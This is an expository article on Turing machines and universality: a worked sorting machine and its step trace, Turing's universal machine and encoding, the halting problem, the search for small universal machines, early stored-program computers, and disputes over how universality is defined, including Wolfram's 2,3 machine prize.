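# Universal Turing Machines and Whether a Learning Machine Can Acquire One

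## What does a Turing machine do?

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of computation in which a finite table of rules controls a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and logicians and computer scientists still use it to define "computable". A universal Turing machine is a Turing machine that can simulate any other, and is the theoretical model of the general-purpose computer. So far, every such machine has been designed by people. It is much less settled whether a brain or an artificial learner could come to act as one through experience.

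The Turing machine came out of a problem in logic. The mathematician David Hilbert wanted a method that would decide, for any formula of first-order logic, whether the formula is provable. This is the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". Someone who found such a method could have presented it without defining "method", but proving that none exists requires a definition, because the proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) gave such a definition and used it to show that the method Hilbert wanted does not exist.

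### The parts of the machine

The tape is a row of squares, each of which holds one symbol or is blank. The head is over one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a fixed, finite set of states. The current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the head writes in the square (possibly the same one), whether the head then goes one square left or right, and which state comes next. The transition table lists these outcomes, with one rule for each pair of state and symbol. Each application of a rule is called a move.

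The contents of the tape, the position of the head, and the state completely describe the machine at any instant, and together they are called its configuration. (Turing's 1936 paper uses "m-configuration" for the state, "configuration" for the state plus the scanned symbol, and "complete configuration" for what is now called the configuration.) The table has at most one instruction for each configuration, so each configuration determines the next, and the first determines the entire computation.

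The tape and the head are aids to the imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a formal definition with only four items: a finite set of states Q, a finite set of symbols Σ, a starting state s, and a transition function

δ : Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q

which takes a state and a symbol and returns a symbol to write, a direction and a next state. The function δ is the transition table in mathematical dress.

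A machine halts when it reaches a state and a symbol for which the table has no rule. Turing did not originally intend his machines to halt. The first example in his 1936 paper starts on a blank tape and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. He wanted machines that would print the endless digits of a real number, so a machine that stopped printing digits was a failure. The modern arrangement, in which a machine starts with an input on its tape and stops with an output, came later. Börger and Glaschick describe in *Logic and Machines* how Hans Hermes, a logician of the Münster school, adapted Turing's machines to yes-or-no questions in 1937 and added an explicit halting instruction in 1952. Emil Post, who had independently devised almost the same machine, had already used a stopping rule in 1947, along with a tape that is endless in both directions.

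### A machine that sorts

The table below defines a three-state machine that rearranges a string of As and Bs so that every A comes before every B. The machine starts in state 1 with its head on the leftmost letter. Each cell gives the symbol to write, the direction to move (L or R) and the next state.

| State | Head reads A | Head reads B | Head reads blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B, L, 2 | B, R, 1 | halt |
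| 2 | A, R, 3 | B, L, 2 | blank, R, 3 |
| 3 | never happens | A, R, 1 | never happens |

In state 1, the head moves right over any Bs. When it meets an A, it replaces it with a B and turns back in state 2. It then moves left over the Bs until it reaches either an A or the blank square before the string, and takes one step right. The head is now on the leftmost B, which it changes to an A in state 3. This swaps the original A with the leftmost B, and the head moves right again in state 1. If no B precedes the A, the machine overwrites the A and then restores it, which takes extra steps but does no harm. Because state 3 always begins on a B, the machine never uses two cells of the table.

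The machine makes eleven moves on the input BAA. In the last column, the state appears just to the left of the symbol under the head, and an underscore marks a blank. The starting configuration is `1BAA`.

| Move | State and symbol read | Write, move, next state | Configuration afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, B | B, R, 1 | `B1AA` |
| 2 | 1, A | B, L, 2 | `2BBA` |
| 3 | 2, B | B, L, 2 | `2_BBA` |
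| 4 | 2, blank | blank, R, 3 | `3BBA` |
| 5 | 3, B | A, R, 1 | `A1BA` |
| 6 | 1, B | B, R, 1 | `AB1A` |
| 7 | 1, A | B, L, 2 | `A2BB` |
| 8 | 2, B | B, L, 2 | `2ABB` |
| 9 | 2, A | A, R, 3 | `A3BB` |
| 10 | 3, B | A, R, 1 | `AA1B` |
| 11 | 1, B | B, R, 1 | `AAB1_` |

The machine is now in state 1 on a blank, where no rule applies, so it halts with AAB on the tape. A move-by-move record like this one is called a step trace. The pair "BAA in, AAB out" records only the input and output of the same computation.

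The same six rules sort a string of any length. The number of moves is exactly one for each B, three for each A, and two for every pair in which a B stands anywhere before an A. For BAA that is 1 + 6 + 4 = 11, and for BBBAAA it is 3 + 9 + 18 = 30. If we added a seventh rule, under which the head in state 1 leaves a blank as it is, moves right and stays in state 1, the machine would still sort its string correctly but would then keep moving right forever.

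Each rule in the table covers one square and one step, and none is about sorting. A person calls it sorting after comparing the tape at the start and the end. Arithmetic works the same way once someone decides how symbols represent numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an addition machine that represents a number n by n + 1 copies of the symbol 1. To add 3 and 4, it starts with four 1s, a blank square and five more 1s. It fills the blank with a 1 and erases two 1s, leaving eight, which represent 7.

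The details of the design have little effect on what a Turing machine can compute. Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that a machine with only two symbols can simulate any Turing machine, and that a machine with only two states can too, given enough symbols. Extra tapes or a two-dimensional tape may save time, but they don't let the machine compute any more functions.

### What the tape adds

A Turing machine that could not write on its tape would be a finite automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads its input once from left to right and changes state at each symbol according to a fixed table. The controller of a Turing machine is such a device. In *Turing Machines*, a set of lecture slides from the University of California, Davis, Panetta builds a Turing machine from a finite automaton by adding an endless tape and a head that can write and move in both directions.

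A finite automaton has no memory except its current state, so it cannot do some simple tasks. The standard example, given in Kozen (1997), in *Limitations of Finite Automata*, is accepting only those strings that consist of some As followed by an equal number of Bs. The automaton would need to remember a number with no upper limit, according to a teaching slide in MIT's *Unbounded Space Computations*. If an automaton with ten states is run separately on each count of As from one to eleven, at least two of the counts, say four and nine, must leave it in the same state. It will then give the same answer in both cases after reading four Bs, although it should accept the string with four As and reject the one with nine. The same argument applies to any finite number of states.

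For the same reason, a finite automaton cannot sort a string if it reads the string only once and prints the sorted version as it goes. While it reads a long run of Bs it can print nothing, since an A may still turn up and would have to come first. It would have to keep the number of Bs in its state, and for a long enough run it has too few states. The sorting machine doesn't need to count the Bs because they stay on the tape. Its state records only whether it still has to write an A.

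At every moment of a computation the head has visited only finitely many squares, so Panetta suggests thinking of the infinite tape as a list that grows when the program needs more room. The sorting machine uses its input plus one blank square at each end. Other computations need far more, and some would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. The tape is treated as unlimited so that a function does not count as uncomputable just because the machine ran out of tape.

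### The Church-Turing thesis

The Church-Turing thesis is the usual answer to how much machines this simple can do. According to the thesis, whenever there is what logicians call an effective method for working out the values of a function, some Turing machine computes that function. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could in principle follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, to get the result in finitely many steps. Long multiplication is an example. The machine may work quite differently from the person, since, as Copeland and Shagrir point out in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, only the inputs and outputs have to agree.

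Conversely, a person can follow any transition table by rote, as a reader can confirm by redoing the eleven moves above on paper. The name also refers to the American logician Alonzo Church, who in 1936 proposed a different-looking definition of the same notion, based on a calculus of repeated substitution. Turing soon proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same functions.

The thesis is not a theorem because only one of the two ideas it connects is exactly defined. "Computable by a Turing machine" has a mathematical definition, but "effective method" is a slightly refined everyday idea, and a proof cannot start from a phrase like "no ingenuity" until somebody says precisely what that rules out. Turing wrote that all arguments for the claim must be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". In 1954 he placed the status of a closely related claim "between a theorem and a definition",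 a remark quoted in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*.

There is still plenty of evidence for the Church-Turing thesis. Nobody has produced an effective method that no Turing machine can match, and every serious attempt to define computability exactly has arrived at the same class of functions. That agreement is impressive but not decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) cites the logician Georg Kreisel's worry that all the definitions might share a systematic error. Confidence would also have been premature in the 1920s, when one might have hoped that a class called the primitive recursive functions contained everything calculable. In 1928, Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside that class. Turing's main argument instead starts from the limits of a person calculating on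 paper and derives the machine from them. This analysis persuaded Kurt Gödel, who had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory.

Some logicians think a proof is possible after all. Saul Kripke, Wilfried Sieg, and Nachum Dershowitz with Yuri Gurevich have each argued from explicit assumptions about computation that a Turing machine can carry out any effective method. But one must still accept that the assumptions capture what an effective method is, and Copeland and Shagrir find no rigorous mathematical justification for that step. This seems right, since the proofs make the informal part of the argument smaller and easier to inspect but don't eliminate it.

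The thesis is also narrower than people often assume. It concerns methods that a person could follow by rote, and it leaves open whether some physical device could produce results that no such method yields. It implies that every effective method has a table, but it gives no way of finding that table, so someone or something still has to come up with it.

### Tables that nobody writes

A person wrote the six rules of the sorting machine. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples and a procedure for improvement, and the procedure produces the behaviour. It usually does this by improving a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more influence than others, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The numbers that set those influences are called weights, and for a given network design they determine what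 the network computes.

Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs come close to the desired ones. The standard procedure, gradient descent, calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The procedure repeats these steps many times.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To write, the model predicts the next token, a program picks a token based on that prediction and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Most current language models are transformers, a network design that computes each prediction by giving different weights to the earlier tokens. A chain of thought is intermediate working that the model writes before its answer. A model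 asked to sort BAA might write AAB immediately, or it might first write out the eleven configurations in order, so that each is in the text when it computes the next.

The sorting table has only six rules, so a learner could memorise them. The table of a universal machine, which Turing wrote out by hand, is longer but also finite. Could a learner acquire a table like that from experience?

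## How can one machine run every other machine's program?

The sorting machine can only sort, because its six rules are built into it. A universal machine also has fixed rules of its own, but it can sort by reading the sorting rules from its tape. Turing first imagined a machine that prints the successive complete configurations of a particular machine M. The printing machine could store M's rules internally and look up each step there. Turing then pointed out that if we think of those rules as "capable of being taken out and exchanged for others", we nearly have a universal machine.

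### Writing a table as a string

Each rule of the sorting machine has five parts: the current state, the symbol under the head, the symbol to write, the direction and the next state. The rule for state 1 and the symbol A is to write B, move left and enter state 2, which shortens to `1ABL2`. With semicolons between the rules, the whole table becomes:

`1ABL2;1BBR1;2AAR3;2BBL2;2__R3;3BAR1`

A fixed translation of this kind is an encoding. The shorthand works only for small tables, because the universal machine has a fixed alphabet and some machines have more states than that alphabet has characters. Turing's encoding therefore writes every name in tally marks. State number *i* is a D followed by *i* As, and symbol number *j* is a D followed by *j* Cs, with a bare D for the blank. If the sorting machine's A and B are symbols 1 and 2, its first rule becomes `DADCDCCLDAA`. The As in this string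 are tallies, not the As that the machine sorts. The full table takes 74 characters. Any machine's table can be written with seven characters: A, C, D, L, R, the semicolon, and an N for rules that leave the head where it is.

Turing also replaced the seven characters with the digits 1 to 7, which turns a whole table into a single number called the machine's description number. The first sorting rule alone gives 31323224311. No two tables share a number, so one can list all Turing machines in numerical order.

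### One simulated step

After the rules comes a double colon, then the current configuration of the simulated machine. The state again appears just to the left of the symbol under the simulated head, so one marker records both the state and the head's position. In the shorthand, the tape starts as:

`1ABL2;1BBR1;2AAR3;2BBL2;2__R3;3BAR1::1BAA`

(Turing's original had no data after the separator, since the machines of the 1936 paper started on a blank tape.)

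The universal machine finds the marker and the symbol after it, `1B`, and searches the description for a rule that begins with the same two characters. The first rule begins with `1A`, so it does not match. The second, `1BBR1`, does. Its last three characters mean "write B, move right, enter state 1", so the universal machine writes a B over the old B, moves the marker one symbol to the right and leaves its value at 1. The configuration is now `B1AA`. This completes the first move of the sorting machine, which exists only as 35 characters on a tape.

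In the next round the pair is `1A`, the matching rule is `1ABL2`, and the configuration becomes `2BBA`, as in the sorting machine's own trace. After eleven rounds the configuration is `AAB1_`. No rule begins with `1_`, so the universal machine halts too.

The universal machine reads only one square at a time, so it needs temporary marks to keep its place during the search. Turing left every second square free for them. The machine puts a y beside each character of the current pair and an x beside each character at the start of a candidate rule, then compares the two marked strings character by character. It works backwards from the last rule, putting a z on the semicolon before each rule it has tried. People compare long names in much the same way. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes a reader looking up Theorem 157767733443477, who has to compare two long numbers figure by figure, perhaps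 ticking the figures off in pencil.

Once it has found the rule, Turing's universal machine leaves the old configuration in place and writes a complete new one at the right-hand end of the tape. For the sorting machine, the part after the rules would grow as `::1BAA:B1AA:2BBA` and so on. The tape therefore holds a full step trace of the simulation.

### Why the universal table never grows

The universal machine needs rules for finding a mark, comparing two characters, copying a marked string and erasing marks. Turing wrote these operations as reusable pieces, like the subroutines of a modern program, and built the whole table from them. None of the pieces depends on the length of the program. If the simulated machine has a million states, some of their names are a million letters long and take a long time to compare. But the universal machine needs to hold at most one character of a name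 in its own state. The rest stays on the tape, like the sorting machine's Bs.

The universal machine's program and data are also both strings in the same alphabet, distinguished only by their position relative to the double colon. *PAC-Learning Gains of Turing Machines over Circuits and Neural Networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) defines an interpreter as a Turing machine that takes two binary strings and treats the first as code and the second as input. A universal Turing machine is an interpreter whose code can describe any Turing machine. A more limited interpreter might accept only descriptions of circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Because code is a string, it has a length, and the paper uses this to define a learner that picks the shortest program consistent with its examples.

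Since programs are strings, other programs can write them. One proof in Turing's paper uses a machine that takes the description of a machine M and writes an endless series of new descriptions. The first describes a machine that prints the same symbols as M, except that it replaces M's first 0 with a different mark. The second describes a machine that replaces the first two 0s, and so on. Compilers also take a program as input and write a translation of it in another programming language.

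### The cost of simulation

When the rules are at one end of a single tape, the head has to travel back and forth between the rules and the data. In *t* steps the simulated head gets at most *t* squares from where it started, so for any given program no trip is much longer than *t* squares. The number of trips per step has a limit that depends only on the program. Simulating *t* steps therefore takes at most some fixed multiple of *t*² moves.

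Turing's own machine is slower. At every step it copies the entire configuration, and for each character copied it crosses the whole tape, including old configurations. By a rough count, simulating *t* steps takes on the order of *t*⁴ moves if the simulated machine uses a new square at every step. Turing only needed to show that one machine could simulate every other, so he had no reason to make it fast.

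More tapes help a great deal, because the universal machine can keep the rules on one tape, the data on another and the simulated state on a third, and no longer has to cross the data to reach the rules. A difficulty remains when the simulated machine has more tapes than the universal machine. The universal machine could store all the simulated tapes side by side on a single tape, but their heads might be far apart, and it would have to move from one to the next for every simulated step.

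Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns found a better method in 1966. Their machine keeps the scanned squares of all the simulated tapes lined up in one place and slides the tapes' contents past it. To avoid shifting everything at every step, it divides each simulated tape into zones that double in size with distance from the head, and leaves some free space in each zone. Most steps disturb only the nearest zones. A rearrangement that reaches the *k*th zone takes about 2^*k* moves, but it happens at most about once every 2^*k* steps, so each zone accounts for on the order of *t* moves over a computation of *t* steps. There are about log₂ *t* zones, so the total is on the order of *t* log *t*. Ignoring constant factors, a million simulated steps take about 20 million moves with this method and a trillion with the *t*² method.

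### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any data, whether the machine described by the program will eventually halt on that data. If it does halt, running a universal machine on the program and data will confirm this. But if the simulation is still running after a million steps, it might halt at the next step or never. No Turing machine can solve the problem in every case, and the proof depends on giving a program its own description as data.

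Suppose some machine H solves the halting problem. Given any program and data, H always halts, and it prints "yes" if the program halts on the data and "no" if it doesn't. We can then build a machine D that takes a string *p*, copies it, and runs H with *p* as both program and data. D then moves right forever if H prints "yes" and halts if H prints "no".

D has a finite table because H has one, so D has a description, *d*. If D halts when started on *d*, H must have printed "no", which means D does not halt on *d*. If D runs forever, H must have printed "yes", which means D does halt on *d*. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

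Turing's 1936 proof concerned a related question, whether a machine keeps printing digits forever. He supposed that a machine could decide this and used it to build a second machine, which goes through all description numbers in order and computes one digit from each machine that passes the test. When the second machine reaches its own number, it gets stuck, because to find the digit it needs, it would first have to find that same digit. Börger and Glaschick trace the shorter argument about halting to Hermes, who gave it in half a page in 1952, and add that the logician Stephen Kleene also proved a halting problem undecidable that year.

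If a universal machine halts exactly when the machine it simulates halts, then a method for predicting whether it halts on every tape would also work for every other machine. No such general method exists, so the halting problem is undecidable even for this single fixed machine. Nozaki (1969), in *On the Notion of Universality of Turing Machine*, uses this to test whether a machine is universal. If a method can predict, for every tape, whether a particular machine will halt, then that machine is not universal in this sense. The test has been useful to people trying to find out how small a universal machine can be.

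### The search for small universal machines

In 1956 Shannon posed the problem of finding the smallest universal Turing machine, measuring size by the number of states and symbols. Neary and Woods (2011) trace the search from there in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, but note that Edward Moore had already published a small universal machine in 1952. It had 15 states and 2 symbols but used three tapes. The early one-tape machines were larger. One from 1958 had 10 states and 6 symbols, so its table had 60 cells. In the early 1960s Marvin Minsky and Shigeru Watanabe competed to find smaller ones.

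In 1962 Minsky reduced the universal machine to 7 states and 4 symbols, or 28 cells, by having it simulate 2-tag systems, which are simpler than Turing machines. A 2-tag system is a set of rules for rewriting a string. At each step it reads the leftmost symbol, appends the string its rules give for that symbol, and deletes the two leftmost symbols. If the rule for *a* is to add *bc*, for example, then *aab* becomes *bbc*. John Cocke and Minsky had shown that a suitable 2-tag system can simulate any Turing machine, so a machine that can run every 2-tag system can also, indirectly, run every Turing machine. Yurii Rogozhin developed the method further and in 1979 presented a machine with 4 states and 6 symbols, which has 24 cells and only 22 rules.

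These small machines seemed to need enormous running times. Cocke and Minsky's method wrote the contents of the simulated tape in unary, where the number *n* takes *n* marks, and this made the simulation exponentially slow. For more than forty years, it was plausible that a machine with a very small table required exponential time. In 2006, Woods and Neary showed that 2-tag systems can simulate Turing machines in polynomial time. Minsky's and Rogozhin's existing machines could therefore run efficiently if their input was encoded better. They are now known to need at most on the order of *t*⁴(log *t*)² steps to simulate *t* steps.

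Nozaki's test rules out universal machines of the smallest sizes. Researchers have found methods that predict halting for every machine with one state or one symbol, and for every machine with two or three states and two symbols. Lyudmila Pavlotskaya claimed the same result for two states and three symbols but never published the proof. As of 2009, this left 39 combinations of states and symbols for which nobody knew whether a universal machine exists.

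### A universal machine with 15 states and two symbols

*Four Small Universal Turing Machines* (Neary and Woods, 2009) presents the smallest two-symbol universal machine in the survey among those with one head and one ordinary tape that is blank except for the input. Its symbols are b and c, with c as the blank. The complete table has 30 cells and is laid out here in the same way as the sorting machine's.

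| State | Head reads c | Head reads b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | c, R, 2 | b, R, 1 |
| 2 | b, R, 3 | b, R, 1 |
| 3 | c, L, 7 | c, L, 5 |
| 4 | c, L, 6 | b, L, 5 |
| 5 | b, R, 1 | b, L, 4 |
| 6 | b, L, 4 | b, L, 4 |
| 7 | c, L, 8 | b, L, 7 |
| 8 | b, L, 9 | b, L, 7 |
| 9 | c, R, 1 | b, L, 10 |
| 10 | b, L, 11 | halt |
| 11 | c, R, 12 | b, R, 14 |
| 12 | c, R, 13 | b, R, 12 |
| 13 | c, L, 2 | b, R, 12 |
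| 14 | c, L, 3 | c, R, 15 |
| 15 | c, R, 14 | b, R, 14 |

The universality of these rules is hard to see because most of the organisation is in the input. The machine simulates what Neary and Woods call a bi-tag system, which works on a string of ordinary letters with one state letter among them. If the front letter is ordinary, the system moves it to the back. If it is the state letter, the system removes it and the letter after it, then adds a replacement for the pair at the back. Suppose the string is *e*₂0001 and the rule for *e*₂0 is to add 1*e*₃. The string becomes 0011*e*₃, and four more steps bring the state letter to the front, giving *e*₃0011. The system behaves like a Turing machine whose tape has been bent into a ring.

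On the universal machine's tape, the encoded rules of the bi-tag system stand to the left of the encoded string. The machine finds a rule by counting, rather than by comparing names as Turing's machine does. It encodes the *i*th ordinary letter as the pair `cb` repeated 8*i* − 5 times. For each `cb` in the letter at the front of the string, the machine goes left and changes one `cb` in the list of rules. When it has used up the letter, the last change shows where the right rule is.

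If a state letter is at the front, the machine counts it together with the letter that follows. State letter number *j* has 8*jq* copies of `cb`, where *q* is the number of ordinary letters, so every combination of state and letter gives a different total. The machine then copies the rule's output to the right-hand end, undoes its changes to the list and starts again. It uses states 1, 2 and 3 for both counting and copying, which helps keep the table small. The halting letter is long enough to take the count past the last rule. The machine then runs to the far end of the list, reads a `b` in state 10, which is the only table entry without a rule, and halts.

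Encoding letters as counts makes the input long. In a bi-tag system with 10 ordinary letters, state letter number 20 takes 1,600 copies of `cb`, or 3,200 squares. The machine is also slow. A bi-tag system needs on the order of *t*³ steps to simulate *t* steps of an ordinary Turing machine, and the universal machine squares this to order *t*⁶. Doubling the length of the simulated computation multiplies this bound by 64. Neary and Woods had earlier built machines with larger tables that simulate Turing machines directly in order *t*² time.

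They also found a two-symbol machine with only six states, but its tape must start filled with an endlessly repeating pattern. Whether that is fair depends on what one allows an encoding to do. The 15-state machine does not require this pattern. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini chose it as the machine for a language model to simulate.

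A learner would need very little memory to store this table. Each of the 30 cells is either empty or holds one of 60 possible rules (two symbols, two directions and 15 next states), so about 178 bits specify the whole table. Finding it by blind search would be much harder because there are about 3.6 × 10⁵³ tables of this size, though nobody knows how many of them are universal.

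## When does a computer count as general-purpose?

A computer can do many different jobs without being universal in Turing's sense. *The Stored-Program Universal Computer* (Copeland and Sommaruga, 2015) distinguishes a general-purpose machine, which does different jobs when given different instructions, from a universal one, which can carry out every effective method. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed an Analytical Engine that would take its instructions from punched cards, a century before anyone had defined what counts as a calculation. Turing stated in 1950 that the Analytical Engine was universal, but Babbage could not have claimed this because he did not have the concept.

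### Programs in memory

The first large computers did not keep their instructions in memory. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly designed ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania. Its users programmed it by rerouting cables and setting switches, which could take three weeks. Howard Aiken's electromechanical computer at Harvard read its instructions from punched tape. To repeat a block of instructions, its operators punched several copies or glued the ends of the tape together into a loop.

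In 1944 Eckert had the idea of storing instructions as numbers, in the same memory as the data. The mathematician John von Neumann joined the discussions and in 1945 wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which described a computer that fetches each instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. By the end of that year Turing had designed his own computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), for the National Physical Laboratory in London. He had studied von Neumann's report but chose a different layout to make the machine faster. His design included hardware specifications and sample programs.

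With a shared memory, the machine could run a new program without being rewired and could repeat instructions as often as necessary. Programs could also change instructions, though von Neumann's report tagged each instruction so that a program could alter only the memory address inside it. Turing's design let a program do arithmetic on whole instructions, which he used for conditional branching, where the result of one step determines which instruction comes next. ACE programmers sometimes used an instruction as a numerical constant because it happened to have the right value.

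A machine can be universal without storing its program in the same memory as its data. The Analytical Engine's program was on punched cards, separate from its data. Konrad Zuse's Z3, a relay computer of 1941, read its program from punched film and had no conditional branching, but Raúl Rojas proved in 1998 that a modified form of it is universal.

### Did the engineers need Turing's paper?

Copeland and Sommaruga argue that the stored-program universal computer was fundamentally Turing's idea and that von Neumann helped implement it in electronics. They cite testimony that von Neumann read Turing's 1936 paper before the war. Julian Bigelow, his chief engineer at Princeton, recalled that von Neumann gave the paper to the engineers to read.

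In *Von Neumann Thought Turing's Universal Machine was "Simple and Neat"* (2020), a column in Communications of the ACM, the historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley find no feature of the EDVAC design that von Neumann could have got only from Turing. The EDVAC report cites Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts but not Turing. The column presents a typescript of three lectures that von Neumann wrote in 1945, one of which explains the universal machine clearly. In that lecture, von Neumann also says that the analogy between Turing's machine and a high-speed computer breaks down because nobody can wait an eternity for an answer, and he spends more than twice as long on McCulloch and Pitts's model of neurons.

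The typescript makes it very likely that von Neumann understood the universal machine while he was working on the EDVAC, a claim that previously rested on recollection. It doesn't show that he used the idea. He doesn't mention it in the design papers, which suggests that he didn't, although the theorem could have given him confidence in the project without appearing in the circuit diagrams. Groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and Pennsylvania had started building computers without any knowledge of Turing's paper. *Martin Davis* (De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues, 2025) reports that most historians now regard Turing as at best one of many contributors to the first computers, and that the Turing machine became a model for real computers only in the early 1950s.

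### The finite-memory objection

A Turing machine's tape has no limit, but every physical computer has limited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* possible configurations. If it runs without outside input, then within 2^*n* steps it must either halt or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats itself forever. Strictly speaking, it is a finite automaton. Its halting problem is decidable, since one could run it for 2^*n* steps and see whether it halts. The American logician Martin Davis accepted that programs must finally run on finite automata, as Calvert, Harizanov and colleagues report in *In Memory of Martin Davis*.

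The objection is correct about any particular computer with a fixed memory. Turing called such a computer "a universal machine with a given storage capacity". But a computer's rules are separate from its memory. If it runs out of room, someone can add memory without changing the processor's rules, whereas a ten-state automaton needs more states, and new rules for them, to count further.

In 1954, Hans Hermes used this separation to prove that programmable computers with infinite memory are universal. Börger and Glaschick note that the memory, like a Turing machine's tape, only has to grow when the program needs more room.

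However, the existing rules must be able to use the extra memory. A processor that identifies each location by a 64-bit address can distinguish only 2^64 locations. To use more, it needs something like Turing's tape, such as an external store controlled by "next" and "previous" commands instead of addresses. A physical computer is therefore universal in the useful sense if its fixed rules would make it universal given as much memory as it needed.

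We also learn very little about a laptop by calling it a finite automaton. If it has eight billion bytes of memory, the number of its possible configurations has more than 19 billion digits, so nobody could write out its transition table or wait for it to repeat itself.

### Two definitions of universality

Turing constructed one universal machine but did not define the class of universal machines. John McCarthy and Claude Shannon asked for a definition, and Davis supplied one in 1956. His definition uses computably enumerable sets. A set is computably enumerable if some program can list its members, in any order and perhaps without end. The starting tapes on which a machine M eventually halts form such a set, because a program can simulate M on more and more tapes for more and more steps and list each tape when M halts on it.

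Call this set H. By Davis's definition, M is universal if H is complete, which means that for every computably enumerable set W there is a computable function φ such that

x ∈ W if and only if φ(x) ∈ H

For example, W could be the set of all program-data pairs in which the program halts on the data. The encoding φ then translates the question "does this program halt on this data?" into "does M halt on this tape?" No procedure that always finishes can solve the halting problem, and φ must finish on every input, so it cannot decide the question alone. However much φ does in advance, M must still do the part of the computation that may never finish. Davis proved that any machine that meets this definition can simulate every Turing machine.

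Davis's definition concerns only whether M halts, while Nozaki in 1969 compared the simulator with the machine it simulates, move by move. One function, λ, translates the simulated machine's starting configuration into a starting configuration for the simulator. A second function, μ, translates the simulator's later configurations back. Applying μ at suitable points in the simulator's run must give the simulated machine's successive configurations in order. For the simulator to be universal, there must be an algorithm that produces λ and μ from the description of any Turing machine.

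### When the encoding does the computing

Nozaki immediately showed that this second definition is too broad. The counterexample is a machine with one state and two symbols whose head only moves right. Its tape initially holds the number of some Turing machine and the number of that machine's starting configuration. After *k* moves, the head is *k* squares further along. Since μ can be any computable function, it can read the two numbers, get *k* from the head's position, and translate the result into what the Turing machine would have done in *k* moves. The one-state machine therefore satisfies the definition, although it only counts its own moves. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) gives a similar example and concludes that the encoder and decoder need limits on their complexity.

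Earlier researchers had excluded such cases by making further assumptions, which Nozaki spelled out:

1. The simulator halts exactly when the simulated machine halts.
2. The configurations of the two machines correspond one to one.
3. A fixed conversion table translates the tape block by block.

Shannon assumed all three conditions, and Minsky assumed the first two. Watanabe assumed the third and a looser version of the first, which treats a short, easily recognised loop as a halt. Shannon would therefore not have accepted the small machines of Minsky and Watanabe as universal, and the records in their competition depend partly on whose definition one uses. The first condition alone excludes the one-state machine, because its head never stops.

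*Some Considerations on Universality* (2009) points out that a finite automaton that writes as it reads can do the encoding and decoding for an ordinary universal machine. Such an automaton has no memory beyond its state, so it can do little of the computation itself. But requiring encodings this simple would exclude some machines that people usually count as universal. Minsky's two-counter machine stores two whole numbers, which it can increase by one, decrease by one or compare with zero. It can simulate any Turing machine if an input number *n* is given in exponential form, for instance as 2^*n*. *Small Universal Petri Nets with Inhibitor Arcs* (2013) notes that the two-counter machine cannot do this conversion itself. It seems fair to leave the conversion to the encoder, because the conversion always finishes and doesn't require running the simulated program.

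### The dispute over Wolfram's machine

In May 2007 Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, offered $25,000 to the first person to determine whether a particular machine with two states and three symbols is universal. Alex Smith, a 20-year-old undergraduate, submitted a proof 47 days later. Wolfram announced in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved* that the machine is universal. By his account, Smith's first version needed a separate universal computer to set up each program, and Smith revised it. A member of the prize committee asked whether the proof met his own 1956 definition of universality.

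Smith had the machine simulate a cyclic tag system, a string-rewriting system that is related to Minsky's 2-tag systems and, like them, can simulate any Turing machine. He first showed that for any number of steps chosen in advance, there is a tape that makes the machine simulate that many steps. To remove the limit, he joined such tapes end to end, each allowing a longer run than the last. The starting tape therefore carries an infinite pattern that never repeats. The machine also has a rule for every state and symbol, so it never halts, and some other event has to count as halting.

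The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, in a thread called *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc*. He drew a comparison with a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine whose tape is limited to a fixed multiple of the length of its input. This machine is not universal, but if a preprocessor adds one mark to the input for each step to be simulated, the marks also give the machine enough tape for the simulation. Pratt thought that Smith's reasoning would make this machine universal too. Smith replied that the preprocessor cannot determine in advance how many steps an open-ended search will take. That is true for a single finite tape, but an infinite tape has room for a section of every length.

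Before Smith replied, Todd Rowland of Wolfram Research had answered Pratt by asking for a machine that is obviously too simple to be universal, yet performs a universal computation from a starting tape like Smith's. Rob van Glabbeek constructed one about seven hours later. His tape is the same for every input, and whoever prepares it needs a universal machine U. For each pair of an input *i* and a number of steps *t*, they run U on *i* for *t* steps. If U has halted by then, they write *i* copies of the letter a followed by a b. Otherwise they write filler. Each run lasts at most *t* steps, so the preparation never gets stuck.

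Van Glabbeek's machine receives a number *k* as a row of *k* marks and searches the tape for a block of exactly *k* copies of a. It finds one and halts if and only if U would halt on input *k*. The machine has three states and five symbols, and it only compares lengths, because U did all the universal computation beforehand.

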